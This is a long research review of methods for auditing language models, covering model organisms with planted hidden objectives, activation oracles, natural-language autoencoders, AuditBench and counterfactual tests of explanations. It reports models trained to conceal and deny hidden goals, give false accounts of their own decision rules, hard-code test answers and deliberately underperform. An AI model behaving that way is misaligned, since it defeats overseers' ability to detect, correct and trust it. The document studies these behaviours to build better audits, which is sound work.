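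Four leading players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are percentages that match whole numbers of puzzles if each stage had 12 puzzles, or 16 for the fourth player.

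| Player | Before | After | Puzzles gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

All four players improved, but that would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to go up or down. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and almost half of the gain came from player 1. Without that player, the score rose from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, which could easily happen by chance. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones. But the scoring may understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

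The bigger problem is that the study had no human control group, although Schut and colleagues did compare their student program with one trained on random AlphaZero positions. A grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's analysis of randomly chosen positions might have improved just as much by getting used to how AlphaZero plays. Without that simple baseline, we don't know how much the extracted concepts helped.

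Go players seem to have learned from a strong program without anyone extracting its concepts. According to Bau Lab's course notes *Week 10*, Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Novel moves became more common and more closely linked to good play. The study is observational, so something other than AlphaGo may have contributed. Still, it makes it plausible that the grandmasters' gains also came from mere exposure to a stronger player.

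## Auditing models with a planted hidden objective

Nobody knew beforehand which concepts AlphaZero used, so the chess study had no known answer to check its findings against. Researchers who study hidden goals in language models can create one by training a model to pursue an objective or show a habit. They usually also train the model to deny this, then give it to auditors who don't know what to look for. They call the exercise an auditing game and the trained model a model organism. The game is a downstream task, and its simple baseline is to talk to the model.

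### The blind audit of 2025

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The audited model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a goal called reward-model sycophancy. Developers train chat models partly with a reward model, a second network whose scores stand in for human approval. The audited model's goal was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, even when the reward model was mistaken.

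*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reuses the model and describes how its makers planted the goal. They first trained it on texts that included made-up documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. This paper supposedly lists 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor who receives an omelette recipe with chocolate in it has found a symptom, but it takes more work to find out that the model adds chocolate because it has learned that reward models favour it.

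*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Their methods included using SAEs, having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue raw text without chat formatting. Forcing the first words of the model's reply recovered partial hints.

Explanations of the successes differ in emphasis. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit the teams' inspection of active SAE features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success on this model depended crucially on access to its training data. Both can be true, because an SAE learns its features from data. In July 2025 Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism,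 but failed with an SAE whose training data lacked the made-up documents. The first SAE may therefore have been an indirect way of searching for incriminating text.

If so, the simple baseline is to search the text directly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a search tool and the corpus containing the made-up documents, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. So an auditor can succeed on this model without SAE features, given the right data. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from that later training and mostly searched there.

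An auditor can also look for a hidden objective without the training data or the activations. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, wrongly half the time, and then stated truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave it secret objectives, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more, and told it to keep them confidential. When they asked the fine-tuned model whether it had a hidden objective, the F1 score for detecting one was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original GPT-4.1, which always denied having one. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

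But Li and colleagues wrote each objective into the instructions at the start of the conversation, so the model could still read it during questioning. In the 2025 audit, the objective was in the model's weights, and a habit of admitting errors may not lead a model to reveal an objective stored there.

### Activation oracles

An SAE gives the auditor a fixed list of features with labels. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles for four models, including Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

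The oracle's prompt gives a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one activation from the studied model at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the studied model's activation and h is the oracle's own activation at that position. The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers are added at the same strength.

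The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracles answered questions about instructions the studied model had received, such as what tone to take. In others, they answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, they predicted the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Every activation came from the original model, not a fine-tuned copy, so the oracles were never trained to read planted secrets.

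Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model built by Cywiński and colleagues. Twenty "Taboo" models each give clues to a secret word, such as "moon", but never state it. The second kind tailors its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing it. The third decodes a hidden instruction in its prompt and follows it without revealing it. Karvonen's team collected activations on prompts that didn't contain the secret and asked the oracle one direct question.

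The oracle beat every earlier interpretability method on all three tasks. On Taboo it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and on the hidden instruction it scored 59% against 52%. In the strongest black-box method, the auditor simply starts a user message with words like "The secret is" and lets the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks but did worse on the third, even though the black-box method needs no access to activations.

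The oracle was also more convenient, which the scores don't reflect. The earlier methods needed pipelines of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task, while the oracle only required the researchers to choose between two wordings of a question. But its answers on Taboo were wrong about four times in five, so they are only leads to follow up. Oracles weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they don't indicate when they are guessing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their own and found that simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

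### Natural-language autoencoders

A question can put ideas into the oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore dropped the question. Their natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. They train the two parts together to make the reconstruction error small:

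error = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error of always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect.

The objective does not reward descriptions for being true or readable, and in early runs the text sometimes turned to gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers prevent this by first training both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text behind each activation. After this training, the fraction explained is 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Shuffling the descriptions' paragraphs, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowers it only slightly, so the two parts don't seem to be passing a code hidden in the wording.

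NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were right more often when they concerned themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes. They could check only statements about the input text, though. Auditors want statements about the model's reasoning, and it is harder to find out whether those are equally unreliable.

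A verbalizer can achieve a low reconstruction error with text that identifies an activation without describing what it contains, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system by Chalnev. That system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the system did.

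To check that the descriptions have some connection to behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the carrot-and-rabbit couplet. They changed every rabbit reference in one description to its mouse equivalent, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two outputs. The model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other lines were incoherent.

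### NLAs on the 2025 model

The 2025 audit itself was the more demanding test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the published game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the made-up documents, then varied which tools and training data the agent had. An agent won if its report established that the target had knowledge of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

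| Training data the agent could search | Without an SAE or NLA | Adding the SAE | Adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no reliable success | no reliable gain | some successes |
| Only the corpus with the made-up documents | did well | no reliable gain | no gain |
| All training data | did less well | no reliable gain | gain |

In a typical win without training data, the agent prompted the model into one of its quirks, ran the NLA over the reply and found descriptions that attributed the quirk to known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the quirks. The NLA helped agents explain the quirks, which is the more valuable finding, but did not help them find more quirks.

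Agents still rarely succeeded, even with NLAs. A second-hand summary by Noqta gives win rates of 12 to 15% with NLAs and below 3% for the baselines.

Two of the researchers' choices may also have helped. They trained the NLA at the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier grader had undervalued it. This change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence.

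*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later took NLAs trained on four original models and ran them unchanged on twelve Taboo models, which are fine-tuned copies that each hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLA descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. These rates are not comparable with the oracle's 21%, which counts answers about whole prompts. The experiment weakens a standard objection that such tools merely reproduce the text the model is reading, because the three copies of each original model received identical input and the NLA gave a different answer for each.

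In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fed the NLA the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. Training the NLA further on such differences improved recovery on models not used in that training, but the method needs access to the original model.

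Anthropic already uses NLAs in its pre-release model audits, on behaviour that nobody planted. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces tests modelled on such audits and adds training to reduce unsupported claims.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model with one objective can't show whether it works in general, and people can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, which has 56 target models and an AI agent that investigates them. The targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include always flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

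Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on chats that demonstrate the behaviour and others on 40,000 made-up documents describing it, a method much like the Oxford paper's. They then trained every model not to confess to the behaviour, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used replies that don't reveal the behaviour. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also used confessions as examples to avoid, and it made confessions rarer. The combinations produced 56 models.

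The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in each condition it receives one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool. Ten guesses make the task easier than a real diagnosis, because wrong guesses are not penalized. A success rate of 35.5% means at least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

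| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced reply openings, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, agent writes the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

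The three best tools are black-box. Each uses a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts and returns all of the target's responses at once. Without that help, the same methods were no better than chat.

The winning tool's lead depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. A model trained on documents will tend to write similar documents when asked to continue raw text, so the tool may be indirectly recovering the training data, as search did in the 2025 game.

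The white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which was used to decode activations from a middle layer into tokens. The tools' average effect also depended on the target.

| Behaviour planted with | Trained not to confess with | Average change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Demonstrations | SFT | less than 1 point |
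| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Across the four groups, these changes average about zero, partly because honesty steering, which adds the difference between activations on honest and dishonest replies, lowered success by 13.2 points overall. The other four tools raised it by about three points on average. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on forced confessions did best. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

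SAEs did help in some cases. One behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the document-trained version with SFT, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, whose labels pointed it towards AI governance. It did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

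Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a separate auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform.

### Why an informative tool may not help

Before the full runs, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool's output without an agent. They gave all the output to a language model in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses at the true behaviour. They also checked whether individual outputs were strong evidence for that behaviour. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

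Agents underuse good tools or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When the agent could write the opening of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing.

A noisy tool can also distract the agent from methods that work. With honesty steering, models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Agents that read summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone, but they did better on a model that defers to users even when the users are wrong.

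The last explanation is that agents can have relevant evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Some of its SAE features had labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An accurate, relevant label can therefore add nothing to the agent's score. Agents also misread black-box evidence, such as test summaries describing a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, which they mistook for sycophancy.

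The design may have widened the gap for white-box tools. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools took no instructions, whereas the successful black-box tools accepted a hint about what to look for. The white-box tools returned results for 50 fixed prompts, and the oracle always received the same question, so an agent that suspected a bias about AI laws could not run the oracle on a conversation about AI laws or ask it about them. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned the tools on targets with SFT only, which could be one reason the white-box tools did worse on the KTO models. They expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the most capable model available.

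### Whether planted behaviours are fair targets

Auditing games rely on planted behaviours resembling those that models pick up by accident, but they may not. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves easily readable traces. The difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's can reveal the training topic even on unrelated text. A flaw that develops over months of varied training might leave no such trace.

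Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, including a more realistic one that worked the quirk into the developer's own data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. They adjusted the training so that models trained to have the same quirk showed it about equally often.

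They also trained fresh "student" models on the replies of a model that already had the quirk. An AI investigator then tried to name the quirk from an activation oracle's answers about unrelated prompts.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Success with the oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk worked into the developer's own data | 10.8% |
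| Copied from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Copied from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The behaviour was about equally frequent each time, so the differences come mainly from how the model acquired it. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to interpret because their training text is unnatural. A student model is trained only on its teacher's normal-sounding replies, not on that text.

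The other tools also varied a lot, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. The strongest results generally required comparison with the original model, which auditors of real systems often lack. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. These results come from very small models with harmless quirks, and larger models may differ.

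These results suggest that the 2025 audit was less demanding than it seemed. The audited model learned about reward-model biases from made-up documents, and document-trained models were the easiest to audit in AuditBench. Three successes out of four on such a model are little evidence that an audit would find a flaw the model did not learn from documents.

Planting a behaviour can also make a model unrealistically hard to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the training often damages the model's other abilities. Two of the cake-baking models showed the quirk equally often (71%), but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens produced words related to the quirk more often in the undamaged model. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank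 correlation 0.76) and chat quality (0.61).

This seems to conflict with the finding that more realistic training makes quirks harder to find. The choice of tool explains part of the difference. Working the quirk into the developer's data consistently made activation oracles and steering less effective, but the logit lens was an exception on the Italian-food quirk. Making a model more realistic in one respect can therefore make its quirk easier to find with one tool and harder with another.

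Wang and colleagues then planted biases that a medical model might plausibly acquire, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models, first with chat alone and then with white-box tools as well. All three tools helped on the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the auditor's average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Chat alone worked best where the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79).

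Biases were not consistently easier or harder to find in models that scored higher on Wang and colleagues' measures of realism. A technique related to the logit lens revealed more in race-bias models with better medical accuracy, but less in gender-bias models with better chat quality. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues did not show that losing accuracy or chat quality itself changes what the tools find.

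Both groups recommend changing how model organisms are built. Szablewski and colleagues want each tool tested on several training methods, including students of DPO-trained models, which are easy to make and hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues propose averaging the trained weights with the original ones, which restored most of the lost abilities. In the one model they traced in detail, the bias was as frequent as before with 80% trained weights but fell below their threshold at 60%. Behaviours that nobody planted avoid these problems, but researchers have no known answer to check a tool's findings against, so they have to score the tool by how well it predicts what the model will do.

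## Predicting how a model reacts to a changed prompt

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's behavior without knowing the true cause, by checking whether what it implies is true. If a model made a mistake because of one word in the prompt, changing that word should make the mistake rarer. An edited input like this is called a counterfactual, and an explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict what the model will do on such inputs.

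Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used this idea to test chatbots' explanations of their own answers. In their simplest example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too, so if it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader. In one actual case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, which contains bacon, would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

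Their main measure is precision. A reader infers the model's answers to several related questions from each explanation, skipping any question on which the explanation has no bearing, and

precision = correct predictions / predictions made

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so choosing the most plausible ones would not have identified the most predictive ones.

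A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a predictor might guess many of the answers without the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor therefore answers twice, first using only the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and then with the explanation added. The explanation's uplift is the gain from the first attempt to the second.

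### Gemma and the random-number function

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied the idea to odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one of their cases, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script defined a function called randomNum(max, min), which returns

Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min

Math.random() returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying that number by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a range of 2 to 11. Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9. The stated range was wrong in 26 of 30 runs, although the output described each step of the arithmetic correctly.

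An AI agent investigated by editing the prompt and running Gemma 30 times on each version.

| Edit to the prompt | Runs with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| max and min renamed a and b | 3% |
| Only min renamed, to offset | 7% |
| max and min renamed multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Only max renamed, to a | 17% |
| max and min renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
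| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

Renaming the parameters to a and b cut the number of runs with the error from 26 to 1. The agent concluded that names suggesting an upper and lower bound lead Gemma to expect a range between them, and that this expectation overrides the arithmetic. The table supports that well. But the agent also marked as refuted the idea that Gemma didn't point out a bug because it was trying to stay helpful, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they don't treat them as ground truth and score only the measured outcomes of the edits.

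### How CHIVE builds the test

The agent's investigation was one of thousands produced by CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues released in August 2026. It has four steps:

1. Sample. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About nine tenths of the prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
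2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Investigate. An agent tries roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. Another model applies the fixed question to every new answer, which gives the rate of the behaviour after each edit.
4. Verify. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Only investigations averaging at least 8 go into the test.

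*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that a reader can almost never use an explanation to predict exactly what text a model will write, though it can narrow down the possibilities. The fixed question deals with this difficulty because a reader can predict whether Gemma misstates the range.

Each investigation supplies up to four claims, each predicting that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by at most 15. Claims in between are dropped so that chance variation in 30 runs doesn't decide the label. For example, the claim about renaming the parameters to a and b is true, a claim about the explanatory comment would be false, and one about upper and lower would be dropped. The false claims are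 not easy to spot, because the agent had selected each of those edits as worth trying. The model that describes an edit for the test isn't shown the edit's effect.

Three filters remove claims that nobody could reasonably predict. One drops vague mechanisms, such as a story's hero changing from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording. Another drops edits whose effect doesn't recur on a second attempt, and the third drops edits that change several things at once. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims passed the filters. AI systems therefore choose what goes into the test, but the labels come from counting the target model's answers.

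### No uplift over reading the transcript

In the test, a predictor agent reads the conversation and one claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to an SAE, an activation oracle or an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had worked in auditing games with planted behaviours. The table gives the AUROC on the Gemma claims for predictors from three companies.

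| Predictor has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens examined. At every setting, Opus's AUROC with a tool was between 0.012 below and 0.004 above the transcript-only baseline, and every 95% interval for the difference included zero. They rewrote the predictor's instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but neither effort produced uplift.

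When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the baseline, which used only the transcript, reached an AUROC of 0.87. Karvonen and colleagues then kept only the claims on which the baseline had been unsure, which lowered its AUROC to 0.78. The tools still added nothing, although they had room to improve on it.

### A missing "because"

The tools changed the predictor's answers, but made them worse about as often as they made them better. In one case where the NLA helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention the difference between models that generate text and models that only encode it, so the predictor inferred that the edit would have no effect. It lowered its probability for the claimed change from 0.50 to 0.25, and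 the change did not occur.

In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site. Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers. The predictor took xqc's fame as the reason for the call and wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

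Each claim has the form "feature X of the prompt drives behaviour Y". The tools' outputs usually included descriptions of both X and Y, which a reader can usually see in the transcript anyway, but lacked the connection between them. An AI judge found an explicit statement that X causes Y in the NLA outputs for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching every token of the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

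Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, they predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001.

When predictors found no stated cause, they tended to decide that the edit wouldn't matter. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. A tool that made the predictor more sceptical of every edit's effect would produce much the same pattern.

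### How far the result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations. The correct answer comes from editing the prompt, so a predictor that could edit it would be running the experiment instead of predicting the result. Steering the model, or copying activations from one run into another, is nearly the same. The test therefore measures how useful SAEs are as a source of labels, but not as a way to change the model. The best possible score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

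Predicting the effect of a prompt edit is a downstream task in Marks's sense, but nobody needs a tool for it, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result. Karvonen and colleagues call the task a proxy. Anthropic uses interpretability tools in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, for questions that researchers can't settle by editing the prompt. One such question is whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. An edit could settle that only if it made the fake scenario convincing enough to remove the suspicion.

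Marks, who supervised the project, gave his view alongside the forum version of the announcement, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He had thought the tools could plausibly help here, and their failure lowered his opinion of their usefulness and reliability. But by construction, tests on inputs and outputs can explain CHIVE's behaviours, so these behaviours lack the kind of obstacle he looks for when choosing tasks. Most are also simple, such as a coding mistake, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations.

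The result still bears on system cards, whose case studies often include statements about what a model believed, such as that it regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a belief is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without it, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as "suggestive evidence". Most of these case studies also lack CHIVE's baseline of a reader who has seen only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

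Another defence is that tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four cases in which the inventors of NLAs had used them to explain a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. For every case and both models, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models a little. One of the four causes, planning ahead for a rhyme, had also appeared in earlier research that the models could have seen in training. Even so, a simple prompt usually produced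 the hypotheses credited to the tool.

### Pando and models that misdescribe themselves

In CHIVE, the transcript was the strongest alternative to the tools. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) controlled how much a model's own words reveal about how it decides. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or possible policy violations. Each input had ten fields, such as a film's genre and running time, and each model followed its own hidden decision tree that used one to four of them. A third of the models were trained to explain the true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to confidently give a false rule based on entirely different fields.

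An agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the 90 remaining inputs. The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a 90% interval of plus or minus about two points.

| Added to the ten examples | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
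|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they gave false explanations, asking was slightly worse than using the examples alone, and RelP worked best. RelP is a modified version of the gradient method, which scores each field by how sensitive the gap between the model's "yes" and "no" scores is to that field. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which estimates how features influence each other and the output, gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

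Zhong and colleagues call the risk of crediting a tool with what the model would have revealed anyway the elicitation confounder. They also prove a limit on what a tool can add for an ideal predictor:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond what the examples, the model's explanation and the new input provide. If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. The gain can't be negative because an ideal predictor would ignore a useless tool. Real predictors don't always ignore one, as Gemini's losses in the CHIVE test show.

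RelP's advantage was larger for finding the right fields than for predicting decisions. With no explanations, RelP had an F1 score of 78.4 for naming the fields in the hidden rule, compared with 61.6 for the examples alone. An agent that knows a rule depends on running time still has to work out the cut-off, and ten examples often aren't enough for that.

Part of the gap also comes from better use of the same ten examples. Zhong and colleagues ran a program that generates many decision trees, keeps those consistent with the examples and takes a majority vote. It uses neither a language model nor the target's internals, and it scored 76.3, 77.1 and 78.5 in the three conditions. In the third condition, where the explanations are false, its score was within 0.2 points of RelP's. However, the program is built on the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model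 would not have.

To see why the tools differed, the researchers analysed the importance scores that each method gave to five of the fields in the car task. Whether a field was in the hidden rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient method's, but no more than 2.3% for the other methods. For the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation. The model may represent a car's brand clearly whether or not brand affects its decision, so a tool that reads the model's representations will pick it up either way. The NLA outputs in CHIVE had a similar defect, because they described what was present without showing which parts of it mattered.

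That makes gradient methods an obvious next candidate for CHIVE. However, a gradient estimates the effect of a small change, so it resembles the interventions that CHIVE excludes. Pando is also easier than most real settings because it has labelled fields, small models and exact rules. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the failures more worrying, since tools that can't help there are unlikely to help with harder audits.

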